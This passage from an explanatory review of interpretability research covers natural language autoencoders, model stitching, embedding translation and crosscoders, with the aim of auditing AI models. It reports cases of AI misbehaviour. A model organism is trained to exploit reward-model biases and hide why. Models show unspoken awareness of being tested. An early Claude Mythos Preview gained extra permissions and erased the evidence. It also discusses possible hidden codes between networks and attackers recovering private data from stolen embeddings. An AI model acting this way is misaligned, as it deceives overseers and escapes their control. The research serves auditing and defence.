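If a description captures something the model uses, changing the description and translating it back into activations should change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with Claude Opus 4.6 on a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the verbaliser's text already mentioned a rabbit, and the model normally ended the next line with "rabbit".

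The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added a scaled version of the difference between the results to the model's activation. The model then wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". About half of the attempts succeeded, and some of the others produced odd endings such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

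This experiment mainly tests the reconstructor, because the added vector comes entirely from two texts. A vector that promotes "mouse" over "rabbit" might change the rhyme even if the rest of the description were false. The edit also contained the word "mouse", so the vector may simply have made that word more likely.

A second experiment avoids the last problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the operator's instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the verbaliser's text did. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the text and added the resulting vector, the model gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector. The edit doesn't specify which number to choose, so it seems to have changed something earlier in the model's decision. However,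 the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

### Tracing a fault to its source

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to a prompt written entirely in English. In one case where it replied in Russian, the descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions kept mentioning the language the model would reply in and hardly ever mentioned any other foreign language.

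The model seemed to be looking for clues to the user's "real" native language. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated reply, and they later found such examples in the training data. I think this is the study's best evidence for the method, because the descriptions led to a prediction that the researchers could check directly, outside the model.

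The descriptions also helped explain why Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored its tools. In one test, a rigged calculator returned 492 instead of the correct sum, 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator. Tracing how features influence the output, a separate method, showed that features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was still reading the question.

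### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves well only because it recognises them. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they could also represent the suspicion without writing it. In one test, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to replace it and that he is having an affair, and the researchers watch whether it blackmails him. In one transcript, the model declined and never mentioned a test, but the verbaliser wrote "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

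To measure this, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and described the activation at each one. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if a grading model classified any of the 50 descriptions as referring to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, and their grades matched the grading model's on 97%.

Among 50 transcripts of real programming work, this procedure flagged two, both about designing tests. The researchers treated about 5% as the noise floor. The rate exceeded this in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the study, gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% for a popular set of programming problems, compared with less than 1% for ordinary conversations with users.

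These percentages depend heavily on the procedure. If the grading model wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, and its errors were independent, it would flag about 5% of transcripts. Tests also differ from ordinary conversations in many ways, so a higher rate on tests could mean that the verbaliser detected the format of an exam question rather than any suspicion in the model.

The researchers therefore also tried to change how strongly the model suspected a test, and checked whether the measure changed too. Adding a vector for "this is a test" to the model's activations raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate. Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic never raised the rate and often lowered it, although several differences were small enough to be noise. This makes the measure useful for comparing two versions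 of a test, but doesn't show that a rate of 20% means the model suspects a test 20% of the time.

The measure can also miss suspicion. On the blackmail test, it found less suspicion than the model had expressed in writing, partly because it sampled only 50 tokens from a long response. But even the descriptions for tokens next to the written suspicion often didn't mention it.

### Auditing a model with a planted motive

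The most demanding test used a model organism that Marks and colleagues created from Claude Haiku 3.5 in 2025. Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second network that scores its answers. Marks and colleagues first trained their model on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes that included chocolate and lower scores to answers that advised people to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why.

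Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave this model to an auditing agent, a language model that could talk to it and use tools. To win, the agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting flaws in reward models, rather than just notice the chocolate. Without access to the training data, agents with a natural language autoencoder won between 12% and 15% of the time, according to Anthropic. Agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools such as sparse autoencoders.

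In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and then found descriptions of it as a known bias of reward models. The autoencoder did not help agents find significantly more of the individual biases. It also did not help when agents could search only the documents from the first stage of training, because they found the Oxford study almost immediately.

An audit that succeeds 12–15% of the time is more useful if the auditor can repeat it. Ten independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would succeed at least once about 75% of the time. But the auditor would then have to recognise a correct report among the ten without knowing the answer.

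The result also has two weaknesses. First, the verbaliser may have drawn partly on its own knowledge instead of reading everything from the activation. The researchers trained the autoencoder on general text that did not include the Oxford documents, but both its parts began as copies of the model organism, which had already learned those documents. Second, the researchers extended an earlier grading rule to credit evidence from a model's internals, although they checked the new rule against their own judgement of 22 reports.

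Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence against the first concern in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They applied autoencoders made for an ordinary model to the difference between its activations and those of a Taboo model. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the Taboo models, even though the autoencoders had not started from a model trained on that word.

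The audit depended on reading the right layer. An autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle of the network produced terms related to reward models, but one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through did not, though it often mentioned particular biases. Earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias near the middle, so the researchers knew where to look, but an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced this problem by feeding activations from 28 layers at once to the verbaliser, which helped it find secrets that were clearest in early layers.

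Anthropic already uses the method on models it plans to release. Bazzani and Mossing report that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain extra permissions on a computer and then removed the evidence. The verbaliser's output described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection.

### False details

These descriptions often contain false statements. The description of the carrot couplet, for example, included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Researchers call this confabulation. For Opus 4.6, claims about the theme of a text were correct 64% of the time, claims about a named person or thing 28%, and claims about other details 24%. The false claims were usually related to the text. A description of a passage about Korean history might name a chronicle from the right dynasty that the passage never mentions.

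Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. They found that 76% to 93% of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the text. These figures include claims that the text neither supports nor rules out, as well as false ones. A separate model could still use the descriptions to pick the true continuation of a text from ten options at least 96% of the time, so the descriptions contained a great deal of information despite the false claims.

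It is less clear whether training makes the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat while writing quality steadily declined. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects both increased as reconstruction improved. The results may differ because Anthropic's models were much more capable.

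### Why a good reconstruction doesn't need a true description

Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders?*, tested how well an autoencoder can reconstruct activations from false descriptions. They asked Claude to write false summaries for the warm start. One summary of an advertisement about a Latin American textile craft claimed that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. After reinforcement learning, 99.3% of the resulting autoencoder's claims were implausible, yet it explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for an autoencoder with a normal warm start. Training also reduced the normal autoencoder's share of plausible claims from 21% to 7.6%.

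Their other experiments show that training does remove useless text. When they added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary in the warm start, the sentence disappeared within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. It was the same in every summary, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. But a false statement can help if it varies with the activation, and the objective then gives no reason to remove it.

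Part of the explanation is that a few true words account for most of the reconstruction accuracy. The last paragraph of a description usually quotes the final token of the text, and even Claude's false summaries nearly always quoted it correctly. An autoencoder trained on only that last paragraph explained 0.67 of the variance. These experiments used a small, fairly old model, so the figures may not apply to Anthropic's largest models, although the objective is the same.

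Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while giving a wrong account of what the activation does. For example, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions from Chalnev's system identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but that simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

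Lek and colleagues found another reason the loss doesn't favour honest descriptions. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and a description truthfully narrows this to left or right. The reconstructor must make a single guess of length 1. If it guesses "left", the squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2. The best possible average without the description is also 2, so the verbaliser gets no reward for a true but partial description.

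Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help remove the noise. In the example, knowing "left or right" now helps, because the noisy copy often shows which of the two is closer. The share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell, and the descriptions stayed about as informative.

| Model | Anthropic's released version | Standard method, retrained | Flow-NLA |
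|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | None released | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Most claims were still unsupported, which is unsurprising, since Flow-NLA also rewards only what helps to recover the activation.

### Tests for hidden codes

The verbaliser and the reconstructor are trained together, so they could develop a private code, for example by using word order to carry information that a human reader would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by changing the descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French reduced the variance explained only slightly, and this reduction did not grow during training. Removing contradictions or condensing the text to two or three sentences reduced it much more, but these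 changes also remove ordinary information.

These tests are good evidence against a code in the wording, but they can't rule out a code in the content. If the verbaliser always writes "Portuguese fishing villages" when a text is about Latin American textiles, the reconstructor can learn the correspondence, and the phrase will mean the same thing in French. Zhang and Turner suggest that something like this may explain why their false descriptions worked so well. Quine's linguist faced the same problem with "gavagai", since a consistent error in translating one way can be cancelled by a consistent error in translating back.

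### Reading the descriptions with care

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that appear at several nearby tokens. Claims that recurred across the descriptions of a text's last ten tokens were more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim also made the reconstruction worse than deleting a false one did, but the difference was too noisy to tell whether a single claim was true. They suggest checking important findings with an independent method, as they did for the language switching.

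Directly rewarding accuracy helps if researchers do it briefly. Bazzani and Mossing used a grading model to reward the verbaliser for true claims about the text and penalise it for false ones. Doing this only in the last 50 steps of training made the claims substantially more accurate. Doing it throughout training reduced false claims mainly by making the verbaliser vague, with phrases such as "likely university setting".

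More training doesn't always help either. All the test scores rose during the first 100 steps, including the score for how well the descriptions revealed a writer's native language, which the target model was poor at reporting when asked. After that, some scores fell even as reconstruction kept improving. For example, the descriptions became less likely to mention how the model had solved a maths problem, perhaps because this information did little to help reconstruct the activation.

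Asking direct questions doesn't avoid these problems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned some of their verbalisers into oracles and found that rewording a question shifted scores by about 10% in either direction. The oracles also gave confident, made-up answers, which were harder to spot because the question suggested what to make up. An oracle asked whether a model represents the user as Russian can guess yes, whereas a verbaliser that mentions Russian unprompted has had no such hint.

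All the evidence that repeated claims are more reliable comes from claims about the input text, which researchers can check by reading the text. No one has comparable evidence for claims about what a model intends or suspects. An error that the verbaliser makes consistently would also be repeated across tokens.

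## Can what is learned about one model be carried over to another?

Researchers have to rebuild most of these tools for every model they study. A probe trained on one model usually doesn't work on another model's activations. With a map between the two models, a developer could reuse a probe for deception without collecting new examples of deception. An auditor could also search a new model for concepts that have no counterpart in an older, better understood one.

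### Model stitching

Paired activations from two language models are easy to collect by running both models on the same texts. Model stitching uses these pairs to fit a map, usually affine (linear plus a constant), from a layer of one model to a layer of the other. The first model processes a text up to its layer, the map converts the activation, and the second model finishes the computation. If the second model still predicts the next word well, the converted activation must contain the information needed for that prediction in a form the second model can use.

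Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, stitched together small and large models from the same family. They trained maps in both directions at once and penalized round trips that failed to return to their starting point. The table gives the loss in predicting the next word (lower is better).

| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Small to large | Large to small | Small to large and back |
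|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.62 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 3.07 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.53 |

The one-way stitches raised the loss by 8% to 39% compared with the model that finished the computation. Some of this increase is unavoidable when the small model starts, because it may not have computed features that the large model would have. But every stitch except the GPT-2 one from small to large did clearly worse than either model alone, so the maps themselves caused some of the increase.

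Converting the small model's activations into the large model's and back lost less than 1%, but this is a weak test. A large model's activations have more entries than a small model's, so a map can store the small activation in almost any form and still recover it. For Gemma, the round trip was nearly perfect, although the same converted activations worked poorly in the large model.

Chen and colleagues also used their maps to transfer probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders between models. Probes from the smaller Pythia model were about as accurate on the larger one as probes trained there. Steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour, gave mixed results. Vectors for changing the language of Gemma's replies worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others, and tended to work better for more common languages. A sparse autoencoder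 transferred from a small model was clearly worse than one trained on the large model, partly because it could only detect features in a subspace with as few dimensions as the small model has. But further training that started from the transferred autoencoder needed 30% to 50% less computation to explain about 90% of the variance in Pythia's activations.

To see which features transfer, the team rewrote sentences to keep their structure but change their meaning. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". A feature for the last comma in a list would be active in both sentences and count as structural, while a feature for food would be active only in the first and count as semantic. In GPT-2, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either well or hardly at all. A good average score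 is therefore weak evidence that the particular concept an auditor needs will transfer.

### Probes and steering vectors need different maps

A probe and a steering vector that point in the same direction in model A may need to point in different directions in model B. To use A's probe on B, one maps B's activation into A's space and then applies the probe. To steer B, one maps in the opposite direction, converting A's steering vector into B's space. Suppose A's activations consist of two numbers, and B stores the first at double its size and the second at half. The direction (1, 1) in A then becomes (2, ½) in B for steering but (½, 2) for probing, and the cosine similarity between these is only 0.47.

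Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared probing and steering using directions transferred between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They fitted maps between the models on 12,800 neutral texts from Wikipedia, then moved directions for truthfulness and positive sentiment from each model to each of the others, which gave twelve comparisons. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probes, and the transferred steering vectors had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own vectors. The probe kept a larger share than the steering vector in eleven of the twelve comparisons.

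The figures for probes are less impressive than they look, because the target's own probes were nearly perfect. A probe whose AUROC falls from 0.97 to 0.90 keeps 85% of its advantage over chance, but it ranks 10% of pairs wrongly instead of 3%. The transferred probes kept only 65% to 79% of the separation between their scores for the two classes. By this measure, they still kept more than the steering vectors in nine of the twelve comparisons. Nine of the comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker set in advance.

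The maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance in activations on neutral text, but only 13% to 47% on the answers and reviews that tested the two concepts. This is a more serious problem for an auditor. Neutral text is easy to collect, but a map fitted on it may be least accurate on the unusual inputs that a deception probe is meant to catch.

Researchers can also fit a map directly to vectors that represent words or concepts. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) matches the output vectors that two models assign to words. Most steering vectors moved this way showed similar trends to the originals, including vectors moved from smaller Llama 3 models into the 8B version. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fits a rotation to some of the concepts that two models share, then steers with vectors for other concepts whose names have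 different word stems. Comparing the result with two controls, a random direction and a rotation fitted to shuffled pairs, helps show whether the map carried the concept over or merely disturbed the model.

### Translating without paired data

An attacker who steals a database of embeddings may have neither the original texts nor the model that produced the embeddings. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, introduced vec2vec, which translates such embeddings into the space of a model the attacker can run. They based it on what they call the strong Platonic representation hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, networks trained with the same objective on the same kind of data, even with different examples and architectures, learn such similar representations that someone could learn to translate between them without paired data.

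An adapter for the first model converts its embedding into a point in a shared space. A network used for every translation processes this point, and an adapter for the second model turns the result into one of that model's embeddings. Let F₁ be the whole translation from the first model to the second, and F₂ the translation back. Training combines four losses:

- The adversarial loss uses networks called discriminators, which learn to tell translated embeddings from real ones while the translator learns to fool them. Other discriminators try to tell which model a point in the shared space came from.
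- The reconstruction loss penalises changes to an embedding that enters the shared space and returns to its own model.
- The round-trip loss is the average of ‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖², plus the same quantity for the other direction.
- The distance-preserving loss keeps the dot products between translated embeddings consistent with those in the target space.

The first three losses can't rule out a consistent mix-up. Suppose texts about football and texts about cooking form clusters of the same size and shape. A translator could swap the two clusters when translating into the other model's space and swap them back when translating in reverse, and all its translations would look real. The fourth loss can detect the swap because football is closer to rugby than cooking is. It would fail only if the whole arrangement were symmetric, like the ring of identical rooms.

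Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on five text encoders (GTR, GTE, E5, Stella and Granite). They gave each encoder in a pair a separate set of a million passages from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries and answers from Wikipedia, with no passages in common. They measured top-1 accuracy, the share of translated embeddings that were closer to the second model's embedding of the same text than to any other candidate. With 8,192 candidates, accuracy ranged from 0.82 to 1.00 across the twenty ordered pairs of models, compared with about 0.0001 for random guessing.

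### How much of this is translation?

Some pairs barely needed translation. GTE, E5 and Stella are all built on an earlier language model called BERT. In the six ordered pairs among these three, the nearest neighbour was already correct 99% to 100% of the time when the researchers compared the embeddings directly. The evidence that vec2vec works comes from the other fourteen pairs, where accuracy was zero without translation.

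| From and into | Test texts | Cosine similarity after translation | Top-1 accuracy after translation | Top-1 accuracy without translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTE into E5 (both built on BERT) | Natural Questions | 0.87 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| GTR into E5 (unrelated) | Natural Questions | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| GTE into E5 | Medical records | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| GTR into E5 | Medical records | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

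The same translators were also tested on medical records, which were unlike the texts they had learned from. Translations from GTR into E5 had almost the same cosine similarity as before, but they identified the right record only 1% of the time. For four of the six related pairs, translated embeddings matched worse than untranslated ones.

A translator can have high cosine similarity but low accuracy when all the embeddings point in nearly the same direction, as those of similar documents may. Suppose two records have the embeddings (3, 1) and (3, −1). A translator that outputs (3, 0) for both has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with each, but its output doesn't show which record is which. In translation from GTR to E5, a baseline called optimal transport, which matches whole sets of embeddings, had a cosine similarity of 0.93 on the medical records and a top-1 accuracy of 0.00.

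The reported scores also come from the best of several training runs. Jha and colleagues did fifteen runs each for a pair of related models and an unrelated pair. Fourteen runs for the related pair reached an accuracy of 0.80 in the time allowed, but only three for the unrelated pair did. An attacker without paired data couldn't measure accuracy, so they would need another way to recognise a successful run.

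Training also depends heavily on its settings. On one pair, removing the round-trip loss, the distance-preserving loss or the discriminators in the shared space reduced accuracy from 0.91 to 0.00. But the complete method also scored 0.00 before the researchers tuned its settings, so some of these failures may have come from settings that no longer suited the reduced versions.

Accuracy ranged from 0.00 to 0.72 when one of the models was CLIP, which had learned from images as well as text. The strong hypothesis assumes the same kind of data and the same objective, so these results don't directly contradict it, but they show how much those conditions matter.

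Even imperfect translations can leak private information. An existing text-recovery method, given only translated embeddings, revealed information about as many as 80% of fifty company emails. This test was lenient, because the language model that judged the results counted a leak of any information as a success.

### A simpler method

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, showed that the same encoders don't need adversarial training. His method uses ordinary geometry:

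1. Subtract the average from each set of embeddings and scale every embedding to length 1.
2. Divide each set into 20 clusters, then pair the clusters so that the similarities among them agree as closely as possible across the two sets. Repeat this 30 times, because a single attempt is often wrong.
3. Describe each text by its similarity to the centres of the paired clusters. Match it with the average of the 50 texts in the other set whose descriptions are most similar.
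4. Fit a rotation to these rough pairs. Then repeatedly translate the embeddings, find their new nearest neighbours and update the map.

Top-1 accuracy was 0.96 to 1.00 for all twenty pairs. A run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec usually took one to seven days on a graphics processor. The cosine similarities were only 0.49 to 0.71 because Dar had removed the average embedding, which accounts for about 30% to 70% of a typical embedding's length. Matching was nearly perfect despite these modest similarities, the reverse of what happened with the medical records.

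The method sometimes settled on a poor solution for GTR and GTE. Dar increased the number of clusters to 30 for that pair, which made the failures rarer, and even the failed runs had an accuracy of about 90%. But he tested the method only on Natural Questions, so it isn't known whether it would do better than vec2vec on medical records.

These results make the strong hypothesis plausible for English text encoders with similar purposes. A map close to a rotation can match almost every text, so the encoders share more geometry than vision and language models do. But both studies drew the two models' texts from the same collection, which makes the two sets of embeddings easier to match. They also translated finished embeddings rather than the activations inside a chatbot that an auditor would want to read.

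### Crosscoders

An auditor who can run both models already has paired data and may only want to know how the models differ. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on both models' activations at once. For each text, it produces a single list of feature strengths fⱼ. Each feature has two directions, aⱼ in the first model and bⱼ in the second. The crosscoder rebuilds the first model's activation as Σ fⱼaⱼ and the second's as Σ fⱼbⱼ, plus a constant for each.

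If only the second model has a concept, aⱼ should shrink towards zero, since it doesn't help to rebuild the first model's activations. Researchers therefore score each feature by

½ [1 + (‖bⱼ‖ − ‖aⱼ‖) / max(‖aⱼ‖, ‖bⱼ‖)].

The score is 0 if only the first model uses the feature, 1 if only the second does, and 0.5 if the two directions have equal length. With lengths of 1.6 and 2, the score is 0.6.

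In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) applied this to Gemma 2 2B before and after its developers fine-tuned it into a chatbot. A standard crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed to belong only to the chat model, but most were not specific to it. They traced the mistake to the penalty that limits how many features are active, λ Σ fⱼ(‖aⱼ‖ + ‖bⱼ‖), which can hide a shared concept in two ways.

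The first is called complete shrinkage. Suppose λ is 1 and a concept contributes 10 to the chat model's activation but only 0.5 to the original model's. Leaving it out of the original model's reconstruction adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the squared error, while including it in full adds 0.5 to the penalty. Including only part of it also adds more to the penalty than it removes from the error. The crosscoder therefore sets aⱼ to exactly zero, even though the concept is present in both models.

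The second is latent decoupling, in which other features represent the concept in the original model. If a shared feature has strength 3 and a direction of length 1 in each model, its penalty is 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. Two separate features, one for each model, also have a total penalty of 3 + 3 = 6 and rebuild the activations equally well, so the loss is no lower with the shared feature.

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues take a feature that seems unique to the chat model and find the multiple of fⱼbⱼ that best fits the original model's activations. They divide this by the multiple that best fits the chat model's activations. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, while a ratio near 1 means both models have it to the same degree. They run the test on what the crosscoder failed to rebuild in the original model to detect complete shrinkage, and on what it did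 rebuild to detect latent decoupling.

To fix this, they replace the penalty with TopK, which here keeps only the strongest features across a whole batch of texts. This removes the pressure to shrink a weak direction to zero. It also discourages duplicates, because two separate features take up two of the limited places. Most of the features that this version identified as unique to the chat model passed the test, including features for harmful requests, false statements by the user and questions about the model's own emotions.

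The researchers also checked whether these features affect behaviour. They added features to the original model's activations, let the chat model finish from there, and measured how much its predictions still differed from its normal ones. Among the 3,176 features that scored as most specific to the chat model, the top half closed 50% of the gap near the start of a response, and the bottom half closed 6%.

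Over whole responses, all the crosscoder's features together closed 59% of the gap, and the part of the chat model's activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. An auditor who read every feature would therefore miss much of what makes the chat model behave differently.

### Models with different architectures

A new model often has a different architecture from the one an auditor already understands. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) notes that an ordinary crosscoder favours shared features, since a shared feature can help reconstruct the activations of both models. The paper's version reserves some features for each model by fixing their directions in the other model at zero. On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model, this version generally found more of the 102 than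 an ordinary crosscoder. It also usually produced more false positives, including shared concepts assigned to one model.

A comparison of Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B revealed a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening this feature made Qwen produce propaganda, while reversing it led to a more truthful answer. The comparison also revealed a feature in Llama for American exceptionalism. A second comparison revealed an unexpected feature that controls whether OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B refuses requests for copyrighted material. Strengthening it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

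To check whether a feature belonged to only one model, the researchers moved its direction into the other model with a stitch, steered both models and had a language model compare the effects. The features for political views and copyright received the highest score for exclusivity. But stitches often weaken steering vectors even for concepts that both models have, as the results for truthfulness and sentiment show, so a transfer may fail because of the stitch even when the other model has the concept. The comparison also depends on chance. Across five training runs with different random seeds or numbers of reserved features, the broad Communist Party feature appeared every time and the American exceptionalism feature four times. Features for narrower topics, such as the status of Taiwan, appeared in only two or three runs.

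Most of the features the method assigned to one model matched no meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend using the method as a first screening, followed by steering and other tests.

Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, reported the opposite error. They compared an ordinary network with a mixture of experts, which sends each word through only a few of its parts. Their standard crosscoder classified many features as shared even though each feature's directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. They concluded that the crosscoder had overestimated what the models share, but this is doubtful because two separately trained models can represent the same concept in unrelated directions.

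They then required some of the shared features to have the same direction in both models. This is reasonable for a model and its fine-tuned copy, which start from the same weights, but there is no obvious reason to expect it of models trained separately. The new crosscoder assigned 3,226 features to the ordinary network and 910 to the mixture of experts. The requirement may partly explain these counts.

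### When a concept has no counterpart

Suppose an auditor finds a feature for deceiving users in a new model and finds no counterpart in the reference model. The concept may be new, but several other explanations are possible.

| Possible explanation | A way to check |
|---|---|
| The reference model represents the concept more weakly, or through other features | Fit the new feature to the reference model's activations, as Minder and colleagues did |
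| The texts used for the comparison rarely involve the concept | Repeat the comparison on texts chosen to involve it |
| The crosscoder missed the counterpart by chance | Train it again with new random seeds |
| The map between the models is inaccurate for this concept | Train a probe for the concept directly on the reference model |

The first check fits a direction from one model to the activations of the other, so both must be in the same space. If the architectures differ, the auditor would first have to map the direction into the other model's space, and an error in that map would look just like a missing concept.

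If a feature passes all of these checks, the auditor may reasonably conclude that the new model has a direction with no simple linear counterpart in the reference model. The reference model may still have the concept. As Jiralerspong and Bricken point out, Llama may well understand agreement with the Communist Party without having Qwen's direction for it. The auditor also can't conclude that the new model's training created the concept, because crosscoders can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in different situations.

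Finding a concept's counterpart in the reference model doesn't prove that the new model is safe. Both models could represent deception, while only the new one uses the concept to decide what to tell people. If both models behave badly in the same way, perhaps because they learned from similar data, a search for differences would miss it.

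## Can concepts be matched between brains, and between brains and models?

Overseers need a map from a model's concepts to human ones, which a map between two models doesn't provide. People's answers give some evidence about human concepts, and brain recordings add to it. The most common recording method in this research is functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a proxy for brain activity. A scan divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, so a person's response to a photograph is a list of numbers, one per voxel, much like a model's activation. As with two models, the numbers from two people can't be compared directly, because the same voxel position may respond to different things in each brain.

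### Three ways to compare recordings

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares a table of distances between a brain's responses to photographs with a table of distances between a model's responses to the same photographs. Researchers usually define the distance between two responses as 1 minus their correlation. They then calculate the correlation between the two tables.

| Pair of photographs | Distance in the brain | Distance in the model |
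|---|---|---|
| Dog and wolf | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Dog and car | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Wolf and car | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The RSA score here is 0.96, although everything is closer together in the model than in the brain. Like CKA, RSA doesn't require matching individual voxels to parts of the network.

An encoding model predicts each voxel's response from a network's activations, usually with a linear map. Suppose a network represents each photograph with two numbers, and a voxel's response is about twice the first number minus the second. For a new photograph with the numbers 3 and 1, the encoding model predicts a response of 5. The encoding model's accuracy on photographs not used to fit it is often called a brain score. Unlike RSA, an encoding model can ignore network features unrelated to the voxel's response, so a network with many such features can still score well.

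Hyperalignment rotates several people's brain responses into a common space, using stimuli they have all seen. Suppose one person's responses to a dog and a car are (1, 0) and (0, 1), while another's are (0, 1) and (−1, 0). A quarter turn maps the first person's responses onto the second's. If the first person's response to a bicycle is (0.6, 0.8), the same turn predicts (−0.8, 0.6) for the second.

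### The noise ceiling

A person's brain responds somewhat differently each time they see the same photograph, and no model can predict the random part of the response. The noise ceiling is the score a perfect model would reach. If 40% of the variation in a voxel's response is repeatable, the ceiling is 40%, and a model that explains 30% has explained three quarters of what it could.

Researchers also use other people's brains as a reference. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) calculates two references from scans of ten people watching short videos. The higher one measures how well the average of the other nine people's responses predicts each person's responses, and the lower one measures how well a single other person's responses predict them. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes that a model should count as brain-like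 only if it resembles a brain as closely as another brain does. The best models nearly meet this standard on some benchmarks but fall far short in one frontal region of the primate brain.

A model can predict a person's brain activity better than another person's brain recordings do, without being more similar to the first person's brain. The recordings are worse predictors partly because they contain noise, which the model's activations do not.

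### Matching brains without shared photographs

Hyperalignment depends on paired data. Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, tested whether researchers could find the rotations without any. They used scans of eight people who had each viewed up to 10,000 photographs, up to three times each, and they trained only on photographs that no two people had both seen. Their method has five steps:

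1. Give more weight to voxels that respond consistently when a person sees the same photograph again.
2. Train an encoder for each person that compresses about 85,000 voxels into an embedding of 128 numbers. Training makes embeddings of the same photograph similar across viewings and embeddings of different photographs distinct.
3. For each pair of people, use mini-vec2vec to find a rotation from one set of embeddings to the other. Repeat this from ten random starting points.
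4. Keep one rotation per pair, chosen so that going from person A to B and then to C agrees as closely as possible with going straight from A to C.
5. Combine the chosen rotations into a single rotation for each person, which leads into a space shared by all eight.

For the test, they used 515 other photographs that everyone had seen. They rotated one person's embedding of a photograph into a second person's space, then ranked the second person's 515 embeddings by similarity to the rotated one.

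| Method | Uses paired photographs | Average rank of the correct photograph | Correct photograph ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
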